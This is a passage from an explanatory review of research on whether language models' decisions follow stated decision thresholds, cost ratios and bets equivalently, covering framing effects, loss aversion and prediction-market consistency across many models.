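| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.27 / +0.27 | +0.12 / +0.04 | −0.42 / −0.51 |

Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing pass, both of them larger models with the original phrasing. In most of the others, the two shifts have the same sign, so the model responded to a bigger number in the same way whichever mistake it described. The worst case is Qwen-2.5-32B with the third phrasing. When a missed diagnosis was described as 20-fold more serious instead of 2-fold, the model's odds of answering HIGH fell by more than three quarters, and they moved in the right direction for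 only 2 of the 768 patients. The results depend somewhat on the numbers chosen. When the comparison was between 10 and 2, Llama-3.1-70B shifted in the right direction on average under all three phrasings.

The activations showed the same confusion. In Llama-3.1-70B, between 68% and 94% of the internal response to a larger cost was the same for missed cases and false alarms. A probe trained to detect larger costs for missed cases also detected larger costs for false alarms, in the same direction. A representation suited to the decision would have encoded the two in opposite directions.

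It is not known whether any of these models shift by the right amount. Liu and colleagues tested the direction of the shifts and their order across ratios, but say they did not test proportionality. In the two successful combinations, the answers for 78% and 85% of patients tended to rise and fall with the ratio as they should, on both sides. Raising the ratio from 2 to 20 should lower the threshold from 33% to 5%, but a shift of 0.71 in the log-odds of a word can't be converted into a threshold without a stated probability to compare it with.

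All four models leaned towards HIGH when the prompt gave no costs. Qwen-2.5-7B flagged 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which leaned least towards HIGH, flagged 51% of the women who did not develop diabetes. Adding a sentence saying that both mistakes were equally costly moved every model towards LOW. That is the correct direction for a model that had been weighting missed cases more heavily, but given how these models responded to larger numbers, the shift may be due as much to the presence of an extra sentence as to its meaning.

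## The same decision worded as a threshold, a cost ratio and a bet

Liu and colleagues could not tell at what probability each phrasing of a cost ratio led a model to act, because their models stated no probabilities. Smolin and Wilder estimate this probability, the fitted threshold, for three wordings of the same decision about the same case: a probability threshold, a cost ratio and a bet. If the wording makes no difference, the three fitted thresholds agree. If the model also follows its instructions, they all equal the threshold that the prompt states or implies.

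### Three domains, nine models and 16 questions

The cases come from three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- *Kidney disease.* The model reads the profile of a participant in a United States health survey and decides whether to recommend screening.
- *Werewolf.* In this party game, a few players secretly have the role of werewolf, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Each case is a transcript of a game between AI models that stops partway through. The model being tested sees only what one innocent player could see, and it decides whether to vote against another player.
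- *Forecasting.* The model reads the materials of a social-science survey experiment with two conditions, A and B. The event is that the average response is higher under Condition A, and the decision is which condition researchers should test next.

Using several domains makes the results easier to interpret. A model might turn down bets on a patient's health because of something it learned about medical advice, but that would not explain why it also turned down bets on a party game.

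Smolin and Wilder tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). Each model answered 16 questions about every case, once each, for a total of 216,000 answers. Twelve of the questions form four triplets, one for each cost ratio (2, 4, 9 and 19), and the three wordings in each triplet are formally equivalent.

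### A triplet of prompts

One of the Werewolf cases stops early on the first day. The game began with eight players, two of them werewolves, and the werewolves have already killed a villager. Only one player has spoken since. The model is given the view of Alex, an innocent player, and is asked about a player named Jamie. Two of the six other survivors must be werewolves, so the probability that Jamie is one is about 1/3 before anyone has said anything revealing.

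With a cost ratio of 9, the three prompts differ as follows:

- *Threshold.* The model imagines that this is the last daytime vote of the game. It should vote against Jamie if there is at least a 10% chance that Jamie is a werewolf.
- *Cost ratio.* The model imagines the same last vote. Sparing Jamie, if Jamie is a werewolf, costs nine times as much as voting against an innocent Jamie.
- *Bet.* Accepting the bet gains 9 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. Declining it pays nothing in either case. The model says whether it would recommend accepting.

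At a probability of 1/3, the right answer to all three prompts is to act. The probability is well above the 10% threshold, sparing Jamie has an expected cost of 3 against 0.67 for voting, and the bet is worth 2.33 points on average. In the triplet with a cost ratio of 2, the same case is a tie. The threshold is 33.3%, the two expected costs are equal, and the bet is worth zero points on average, so a model could reasonably give different answers to the three prompts. A mismatch on one case is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect, and Smolin and Wilder instead look for a pattern across hundreds of cases.

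The bet prompt also changes the task. The threshold and cost prompts ask the model to cast a vote, while the bet prompt leaves out the imagined last vote and asks for advice about a gamble on Jamie's role.

### Estimating the threshold from the answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number between 0 and 1 underlies all of a model's answers about a case. They call this number a latent belief, z, and infer it from the answers because they don't observe it directly.

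The stated probability sets the scale for z. In the fitted model, it is a noisy reading whose average is z, so z = 0.20 means the language model would state 20% on average. Without the stated probabilities, the scale would be arbitrary, because doubling the log-odds of every z and halving the language model's sensitivity to them would predict the same decisions but give different threshold estimates.

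For each decision question, the chance that the model acts depends on z through

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is its log-odds. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. The model acts half the time when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when logit(z) = −α/β. The fitted threshold is therefore

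logit⁻¹(−α/β) = 1/(1 + e^(α/β)).

This has the same form as the decision threshold 1/(1 + r), so e^(α/β) is the cost ratio that the model acts on.

Suppose that for one question α is 3 and β is 2 (invented values). Then −α/β is −1.5, and the fitted threshold is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18.2%. If the prompt gives a cost ratio of 9, the model should start acting at 10%, but it acts as if the ratio were about 4.5.

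As in the revealed-preference fit, a steeper slope means more consistent decisions around the same threshold. With these values, the model acts 27% of the time when z is 0.12 and 79% of the time when z is 0.30. If α were 12 and β were 8, the threshold would still be 18.2%, but the model would act 2% of the time when z is 0.12 and more than 99% of the time when z is 0.30.

The next table extends the example to a full triplet with a cost ratio of 9. All of its values are invented.

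| Wording | α | β | Fitted threshold | Implied cost ratio | Chance of acting at z = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.6 | 3 | 10% | 9.0 | 92% |
| Cost ratio | 3.0 | 2 | 18% | 4.5 | 56% |
| Bet | 1.7 | 2 | 30% | 2.3 | 25% |

This imaginary model follows the threshold instruction accurately, responds too weakly to the cost ratio and has a strong bias against betting. When it assigns a probability of 20%, it nearly always acts under the threshold wording but usually refuses the bet.

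Smolin and Wilder leave the instructed threshold out of this equation, so the fit does not bias the estimates towards the right answer. They also keep the equation simple, because a flexible enough curve could fit almost any set of answers without showing that the answers depend on a belief in a sensible way. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder similarly points out that any behaviour can be made to look rational if an observer attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve, but it predicted the models' answers no better.

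Like an implied cost ratio, a fitted threshold can be misleading if the stated probabilities are systematically wrong. But such errors can't explain why a model has a higher threshold for bets than for stated costs, because both thresholds are calculated from the same stated probabilities. The evidence for framing effects is therefore more reliable than the evidence about how far a model departs from its instructions.

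### Fitted thresholds in weak and strong models

Smolin and Wilder show the fitted thresholds for three of the nine models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones, and the less capable a model was, the further its thresholds were from them.

In the weaker models, the thresholds also differed systematically between wordings that should have been equivalent. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under another wording. Smolin and Wilder report that these effects are largely absent in the strongest models. Their paper plots the thresholds without giving their values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

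A model with a higher threshold for bets turns down gambles that are favourable by its own estimate. If its threshold for the 9-to-1 bet were 30%, as in the invented table, it would usually refuse bets with an expected gain of up to 2 points. Risk aversion could explain such refusals, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the refusals are irrational.

Smolin and Wilder find that the weaker models' actions still varied systematically with z under all three wordings, which suggests that these models used some estimate of how likely the event was. But they lacked a consistent way to turn that estimate into a decision. A developer may therefore find a weak model useful for ranking patients by risk even if its yes-or-no answers can't be trusted to follow a stated threshold.

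Terra also followed its instructions better than the four models in the diagnostic study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, although those models could also defer.

Terra was not OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast and affordable option. If framing effects continue to shrink as capability rises, they should be even smaller in Sol, but Smolin and Wilder did not test that model.

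Small models still matter because some organisations need to run a model on their own hardware or keep costs down. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small models on a benchmark with eight equivalent framings. When the models answered without reasoning first, they contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions. Smolin and Wilder asked every model to reason before answering, so their results may understate framing effects in systems that answer immediately.

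### Predicting one wording from the other two

If a model applies the same rule under every wording, its answers to two of the wordings should predict its answers to the third. Smolin and Wilder test this with a second equation, in which the instructed threshold, written τ, appears explicitly:

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

All the questions now share one α and one β. The researchers estimate both from the eight questions in two of the wordings, then predict the decisions on the four questions in the remaining wording.

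For the most capable models, the predictions had AUROCs close to 1 and R² values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but they were much less accurate for the weaker models. AUROC measures only how well the predictions rank the cases. R² is the fraction by which the predictions reduce squared error compared with always predicting the average answer to each question.

R² is more useful than AUROC for detecting framing effects. Suppose the threshold and cost wordings give α = 0 and β = 4, so the model follows those instructions without bias. For a case with z = 0.20, the rule predicts that the model will accept the 9-to-1 bet 96% of the time. If the model's actual threshold for that bet is 30%, it accepts only 10% of the time. This error lowers R², but AUROC can stay high despite the large framing effect, because the model is still more likely to accept the bet when z is higher and the ranking of cases for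 that question remains correct.

Good predictions show that one rule covers all three wordings, but that rule may differ from the one the user asked for. If α is not zero, every threshold shifts by the same amount in log-odds. For example, when α/β is −0.69, the odds at every threshold double, so an instructed threshold of 10% becomes 18.2% and one of 33.3% becomes 50%. A model with this bias would be consistent across wordings but would always use a higher threshold than instructed. The evidence that Terra largely follows its instructions therefore comes from the fitted thresholds, not from these predictions.

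Poor predictions can also have more than one cause. The second equation assumes that a model's own threshold moves by as much as the instructed threshold does. In the triage study by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, the thresholds of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. The equation would predict such models' decisions badly even if they gave identical answers under every wording. Some of the inaccuracy for weak models may therefore come from a weak response to the numbers in the prompt rather than a response to how the prompt presents them.

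The predictions for capable models also held up in a harder test, where the researchers estimated the rule in two domains and applied it to a new wording in a new domain. A hospital that had measured how a capable model responds to stated costs could reasonably forecast how the model would respond to an equivalent threshold. With a weak model, it would need to test the exact wording it planned to use.

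### Other differences between the prompts

The three wordings have formally equivalent payoffs, but their answer options differ. The table gives the two options for each question, slightly shortened.

| Domain | Threshold | Cost ratio | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | Screen / Do not screen | Recommend screening / Recommend not screening | Accept / Decline |
| Werewolf | Vote to eliminate / Do not vote to eliminate | Vote to eliminate / Do not vote to eliminate | Accept / Decline |
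| Forecasting | Prioritise Condition A / Prioritise Condition B | Prioritise Condition A / Prioritise Condition B | Accept / Decline |

In the kidney domain, the options change with every wording, so a difference between two fitted thresholds could come from the options rather than from how the prompt expresses the payoffs. In Werewolf and forecasting, the threshold and cost-ratio wordings have the same options, so the comparison between them is cleaner. No domain allows an equally clean comparison with bets.

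A model may also decline a bet because of a bias toward doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions as worse than equally harmful failures to act. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. In Smolin and Wilder's forecasting questions, the model can do nothing only when the decision is worded as a bet, because the other two wordings make it choose a condition to test. If a bias toward inaction explains the higher thresholds for bets, the gap between bets and the other wordings should be largest in forecasting. Smolin and Wilder do not discuss whether it is.

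A smaller concern is that the option to act always comes first, with the label A. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), language models' answers can change with the order and labels of the options as well as with the wording. A general preference for the first option would lower the fitted thresholds under every wording, so it is unlikely to explain why the thresholds are higher for bets. But it could make a model seem more willing to act than it is. Reversing the options in half of the prompts would test for this.

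The kidney prompts are also ambiguous because screening has a cost even when the patient is sick. The intended calculation assigns zero cost to every correct decision, but only the forecasting prompt includes this rule. A model might reasonably treat a test as costing 1 unit for every patient and a missed case as costing r units. Screening would then always cost 1, not screening would cost p × r on average, and the threshold would be 1/r instead of 1/(1 + r).

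| Cost ratio in the prompt | Intended threshold | Threshold if every test costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.3% |

The two readings give nearly the same threshold at a ratio of 19, but at a ratio of 2 the second reading raises it by almost 17 percentage points. A model that adopted the second reading would seem to respond too weakly to the stated costs, although its arithmetic was correct. The difference between readings can't explain higher thresholds for bets, since the bet prompt states every payoff.

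The threshold prompts in the kidney and Werewolf domains also have a gap, because they specify when the model should act but not explicitly what it should do below the threshold. A model that screened a patient at 8% after being instructed to screen at 10% or more would violate the obvious intent of the instruction but not its literal wording. The forecasting prompt avoids this with an explicit instruction to choose Condition B otherwise.

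The triage study has a better-controlled pair of prompts. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues ask the same question in the threshold and cost wordings, define the YES and NO options identically, and state what to do on each side of the threshold. They also published every model's answers to both sets of prompts, so other researchers can compare the two wordings patient by patient, but the data include no bets.

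### The range of thresholds and the missing cases

All of Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds lie between 5% and 33.3%. Missing the event is always worse than a false alarm, so the results don't show how models behave when the reverse is true. The range also makes it harder to explain why models' fitted thresholds are too high. A model that acted whenever the event was more likely than not, regardless of the instructions, would have a fitted threshold of 50%, which is above all four instructed values. A model that tended to avoid bets would also have thresholds that were too high.

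Testing thresholds above 50% would distinguish these explanations. Suppose a bet gains 1 point or loses 4, which makes the threshold 80%. A model that dislikes bets would accept only at probabilities well enough above 80%, while a model whose threshold shifts towards 50% would accept at some probabilities below 80%. The triage study used thresholds of up to 91% but no bets. The benchmark by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues includes bets and thresholds of up to 91%, but only for small models.

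The tendency to act as if the threshold were 50% may be strongest in forecasting. A threshold of 10% there means prioritising Condition A even when Condition B is probably better. That is the right decision under the stated costs, but it conflicts with the usual aim of testing the more promising condition. A weak model might follow that aim instead and choose whichever condition it thinks is more likely to win.

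Low thresholds also leave fewer informative cases when the event is common. Among the test cases, the player in question was a werewolf 48% of the time, Condition A had the higher average 40% of the time, and kidney disease was present 18% of the time. If a model gives most Werewolf cases a probability above 33%, it should act on them under all 12 questions. Those cases then provide little information about its thresholds, because the estimates depend on the few cases in which it refuses.

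Extremely lopsided answers seem to have been uncommon. For a separate analysis, Smolin and Wilder excluded any decision question on which a model chose one of the two options fewer than six times in a test set of about 100 cases per domain. This removed 15 of 351 combinations of model, domain and question. Less extreme imbalances would still make a threshold imprecise, particularly at 5%.

The researchers also dropped every case for which they could not read all 16 of a model's answers. They kept at least 95% of cases in every domain for most models, and all cases for GPT-5.6 Terra. But they kept only 81% of Werewolf cases for Gemma 3 4B, and 63% of Werewolf cases and 80% of forecasting cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

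A single unreadable answer among 16 removes the whole case, so if unreadable answers occurred independently, a rate of about 3% would remove 37% of the cases. If they were concentrated in long or confusing transcripts, the remaining cases would be easier than average, and the weaker models would probably look more consistent than they are. The contrast between Gemma 3 4B and Terra in Werewolf might then be somewhat larger than the fitted thresholds suggest. The kidney and forecasting results for these two models don't have this problem, because neither model lost any cases there.

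## Whether a difference between equivalent wordings is a mistake

Smolin and Wilder's weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets than for the other wordings. The argument that this is a mistake has three premises:

1. The wordings imply the same decision threshold.
2. The model has the same evidence each time, so it has the same belief about the event.
3. A consistent agent with one belief makes the same choice whenever the threshold is the same.

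If all three premises are true, a model that screens a patient under a cost ratio of 9 but declines the matching bet is inconsistent. However, the first premise is true only of some agents. Smolin and Wilder claim that their wordings are equivalent for a risk-neutral agent, but their prompts don't include an instruction to be risk-neutral.

The argument also relies on the old idea that bets measure belief. Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, discusses measuring the strength of a person's belief by the lowest odds at which they would bet on it. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability by the price at which they would take either side of a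 bet. He showed that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### Why a loss-averse agent can choose differently

The cost wording and the bet have different payoffs, in points:

| Outcome | Cost ratio of 9 | Bet that gains 9 or loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act, and the event occurs | 0 | +9 |
| Do not act, and the event occurs | −9 | 0 |
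| Act, and the event does not occur | −1 | −1 |
| Do not act, and the event does not occur | 0 | 0 |

If the event occurs, the agent ends up with 9 more points under the bet wording than under the cost wording, whatever it chose. A risk-neutral agent can ignore those points because its choice doesn't affect them, but they matter to an agent that treats gains and losses differently, because they turn a loss of 9 into zero and zero into a gain of 9.

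An agent that gives losses twice the weight of gains accepts the bet when 9p ≥ 2(1 − p), so its threshold is 2/(2 + 9), or 18.2%. Under the cost wording, both errors are losses. The expected weighted loss is 2 × 9 × p from not acting and 2 × (1 − p) from acting, so the doubling cancels and the threshold is still 10%. At a probability of 12%, this agent screens the patient but declines the bet, although its belief and its attitude to losses are the same in both cases.

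Ordinary risk aversion also gives the two wordings different thresholds, but it moves both of them. An agent might value a gain of 9 points as if it were 7, a loss of 9 as if it were 12, and a loss of 1 as 1. Its threshold would then be 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%, for the bet and 1/(1 + 12), or 7.7%, for the cost wording. For this agent, screening works like insurance because it risks a small loss to avoid a large one, whereas accepting the bet adds risk.

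The best-known experiment on framing is a stricter test, because its two versions describe the same outcomes. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. People's attitude to the number of deaths can't by itself explain the reversal. Kahneman and Tversky explain it with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can change that point.

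Even this result may not simply be an error. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites work by David Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for how people interpret the numbers. If someone takes "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people die" to mean at least 400, they have good reason to prefer the certain option only when the options are described in terms of people saved.

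### Telling the explanations apart

A model may also add costs of its own. If a prompt sets the costs at 9 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, it is unclear whether the 1 includes a healthy patient's anxiety after an unnecessary test. If the model adds a further cost of 1 to a false positive, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/(2 + 9), or 18.2%, the same as the loss-averse agent's threshold for the bet. The bet doesn't lead to screening, so this model adds no such cost and its threshold for the bet stays at 10%.

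A single threshold of 18% therefore isn't enough to identify its cause. The next table shows the thresholds that six imaginary agents would have, measured on their stated probabilities. The last two columns show the effects of multiplying the stakes of the bet by ten and of shortening its odds.

| Agent | Threshold of 10% | Cost ratio of 9 | Gain 9, lose 1 | Gain 90, lose 10 | Gain 2, lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
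| Risk-neutral | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 33.3% |
| Counts losses double | 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Adds 1 to the cost of a false positive | 10% | 18.2% | 10% | 10% | 33.3% |
| Dislikes betting, as if each bet cost 0.8 points | 10% | 10% | 18% | 10.8% | 60% |
| Misreads the gain as including the returned stake | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 50% |
| States twice the odds it acts on | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 50% |

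The 9-to-1 bet alone can't distinguish between an agent that counts losses double, one that dislikes betting and one that overstates its odds, because all three have a threshold of about 18%. The threshold wording identifies the agent that overstates its odds. Raising the stakes then separates the other two, because it reduces the effect of a fixed dislike of betting but not the effect of counting losses double.

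Of these explanations, only misreading the odds is a plain error about the question. It has little effect at long odds and a large effect at short odds. Smolin and Wilder reduce the risk of misreading by writing "net gain" and "net loss" in their bets. They also vary the odds, which helps to detect this error. But the possible loss is always 1 point, so their data can't show whether a reluctance to bet would fade at higher stakes.

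Loss aversion and added costs can't explain why a model departs from a threshold instruction, because the instruction mentions no gains, losses or errors. The model may instead have stated a probability that it doesn't act on, misunderstood the instruction or disregarded it. For the user, all three are faults, though the first is in the stated probability rather than the decision.

### Whether the belief stays the same

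The second premise can fail because the odds in a bet can be evidence of how likely the event is. If a bookmaker offers someone 9 to 1, that person might infer that the bookmaker thinks the event is unlikely and lower their own estimate. The prompts in Smolin and Wilder's study mention no bookmaker, but language models learn from text in which odds usually reflect someone's opinion. If a model lowers its estimate for this reason, declining the bet may be consistent with the new estimate. Asking for the probability and the decision in the same response, as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues do, would help detect a change in the estimate.

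A belief can also be a range of probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a patient's risk is somewhere between 8% and 16%, and judges each action by its worst case. The worst case for accepting the 9-to-1 bet is a risk of 8%, where the agent would lose 0.20 points on average, so it declines. Under the cost wording, screening costs at most 0.92 on average and not screening costs up to 1.44, so the agent screens. The decisions differ because declining the bet avoids the uncertainty altogether, and no option in the cost wording does.

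Economists call this reluctance to rely on unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found strong ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small model run with reasoning. It tended to prefer a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown chances. But it showed little loss aversion in gambles with stated, equal chances of a gain or a loss. Experiments with stated odds may therefore miss a reluctance that appears when a model has to estimate a patient's risk itself.

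### How models treat gains, losses and risk

The best evidence on loss aversion comes from gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of how heavily each model weighted losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Common estimates for people are 1.96 and 2.25.

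If each point is worth the same however many are at stake, these weights imply a threshold for the 9-to-1 bet of between 8.9% and 15.0% for the models and 18% to 20% for people. Loss aversion in models could therefore produce a modest gap between bets and costs, but probably not a large one. This conversion assumes that a model treats a bet on a patient's illness the same way it treats a coin toss for money.

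Llama 3.1 70B is in both this study and Smolin and Wilder's. It took the gamble in 73% of the cases where the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure amount, and in 21% of the cases where it had a lower one. Loss aversion might explain some of the times it refused a better gamble, but not the times it accepted a worse one. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones. When the two options had equal expected value, most models took the sure amount.

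*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, six of which were intermediate training versions of others. Each model answered 324 questions ten times. The questions came from three pairs of gambles, which the researchers presented as gains or as losses, in both orders, and with different requests for an explanation. Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others listed past payoffs.

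The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely unaffected by the order of the options or by whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were affected by both. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came much closer to maximising expected payoff than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

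The result for reasoning models is convincing, because the leading models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff. The result for conversational models is harder to interpret, because the gain and loss versions described different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500, and the loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. An agent that maximises expected payoff would gamble in the gain version and accept the certain loss in the other, so Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice reverses.

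By that measure, an agent that takes the certain option both times is completely inconsistent, although a steady dislike of risk would explain its choices. A person who takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, is completely consistent. This may partly explain why the 360 people in the study seemed less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models did. The study also can't measure loss aversion well, because every pair contained only gains or only losses, so weighting losses more heavily would never make one option better than the other.

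In August 2025, Payne reached a different conclusion about reasoning models. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning) on stories about sport, business, careers and international crises. Every story offered a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. The table combines the five models' choices in four of the stories.

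| Story | Certain option, loss version | Certain option, gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

The effect was large in the championship game, almost absent in the merger and reversed in the career story. Models that reasoned at length were no less susceptible than the others. But when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation, they almost always answered that the options were equally good. When he required them to pick one, they chose the certain option every time, in both versions.

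The largest of these effects is also the easiest to defend. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a certain half-point lead is very valuable. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, and preventing another half point is almost worthless. A coach who cares about the title should treat these situations differently, even though the expected points are equal. The two versions of the border dispute are more similar, but they still differ by more than a word or two. In one, the land rightfully belongs to the model's country, and in the other, the crisis is described as an opportunity to expand.

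These stories may explain why the two studies got different results for reasoning models. Ge and colleagues gave the models little besides amounts and probabilities. Payne did the same in his mathematical version, and the effect disappeared. Payne also gave every option the same expected value, so a model could choose any of them without losing points on average. His results therefore show how models break ties, not how far a story would move a decision threshold.

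*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using two versions of each of four scenarios with the same facts. All six models answered without reasoning first. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option 100% of the time when the prompts described what would be saved and 38% when they described what would be lost. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79. Because the outcomes were identical, these gaps are much harder to excuse than a difference between responses to a cost ratio and to a bet.

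The gaps usually shrank when the models could read more about the options. When they could read up to four short cards on matters such as cost, timing and side effects, GPT-4.1's gap was only 4 points, though GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so the certain option may have become good enough for the models to choose it under either wording.

Wording can also change a model's probabilities without changing its decision. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In one scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave to the risky option by about 11 points on average, whereas people usually shift toward the risky option.

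### Preferences that nobody asked for

Loss aversion can make refusing a bet consistent but not necessarily sensible. A person who loses money has less to live on, but a lost point in these prompts has no further consequences. Refusing good bets also forgoes more points as a model makes more decisions. At a probability of 15%, an agent that counts losses double declines the 9-to-1 bet, which is worth 0.50 points on average. Accepting 100 independent bets of this kind would gain 50 points on average, with only about a 6% chance of an overall loss. Even an agent that counted an overall loss double would do better to accept the whole series.

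There is a case for loss aversion when the money is real and belongs to the user. Marks and Vollberg point out that people don't value money in proportion to its amount, so a system that maximises expected returns may take risks that its users find unacceptable. A model that trades on someone's behalf should therefore apply that person's attitude to risk, which the model's own reluctance may not match.

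The same reply applies to added costs. A user who states that a missed disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test presumably wants the model to use that ratio. If the model adds another cost without disclosing it and so leaves a patient with a 14% risk unscreened, the expected loss by the user's ratio is greater than that of screening by the equivalent of 0.4 unnecessary tests. If the user seems to have forgotten something, the model's response can mention it and still apply the stated costs.

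A dislike of gambling is easier to understand, since Smolin and Wilder ask whether the model would *recommend* accepting, and a cautious adviser has reason to discourage betting. But no money changes hands in their prompts. If a model declines because the question contains the word "bet", it is responding to an association and not to the payoffs. Researchers could test this by listing the same four payoffs without calling them a bet.

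Anyone who attributes a refusal to a preference should also check that the preference appears elsewhere. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and separately to price each gamble. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second. If both answers reveal which gamble a person prefers, the preference must have depended on the method of asking.

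Models' attitudes to gains and losses can be similarly unstable. Marks and Vollberg asked nine models to rate how each outcome would feel, using a separate prompt for each. Eight rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts. A model's high threshold for accepting bets is therefore weak evidence of loss aversion unless it also weighs losses more heavily than gains in other choices.

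## Bets and contracts that contradict a stated probability

Loss aversion or a dislike of gambling can explain why a model turns down a bet that is favourable by its own estimate, but not why it would take the opposite bet. Traders in a prediction market can bet for or against an event, so researchers can compare the direction of a model's bet with its stated probability without first working out how cautious the model is.

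### The direction test

In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event occurs and a "no" share pays $1 if it does not. If a "yes" share costs q dollars, a "no" share costs 1 − q, ignoring fees. A trader who gives the event a probability of p expects to make p − q on each "yes" share and q − p on each "no" share, so a risk-neutral trader buys "yes" if p is above q and "no" if p is below q. The buyer of a "yes" share gains 1 − q or loses q, so the cost ratio r is (1 − q)/q and the decision threshold, 1/(1 + r), equals the price q.

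In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models to bet on whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market probability was 45.4%. Suppose a model has stated a probability of 30% (an invented figure). At that probability, a "yes" share costs 45.4 cents and is worth 30, an expected loss of 15.4 cents. A "no" share costs 54.6 cents and is worth 70, an expected gain of 15.4 cents, so the model should buy "no". If "yes" cost 20 cents, the model should buy "yes", even though its stated probability is below 50%.

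Risk aversion affects how much to bet. A common rule is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth (*Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, 2026). Under this rule, a trader betting "no" stakes a fraction (q − p)/q of their money, or $34 out of $100 in this example. A more cautious trader would stake less, which makes sense if the 30% might be wrong. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) warns that a poor forecast can lead to oversized bets, because the Kelly criterion treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a real advantage.

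Very cautious traders may not bet at all. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes simulated markets in which every trader is a GPT-5.2 agent. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded and kept most or all of their money elsewhere.

However, caution can't justify buying "yes" at 30%, because that bet loses money on average and also makes the trader's wealth less certain. Suppose the trader has money W, makes a profit X from the bet and values wealth according to a function u. If the trader is risk-averse, the expected value of u(W + X) is at most u(W + the average of X), which is below u(W) whenever the average profit is negative. Not betting is therefore always better than betting on the wrong side. Loss aversion makes the losing bet even less attractive.

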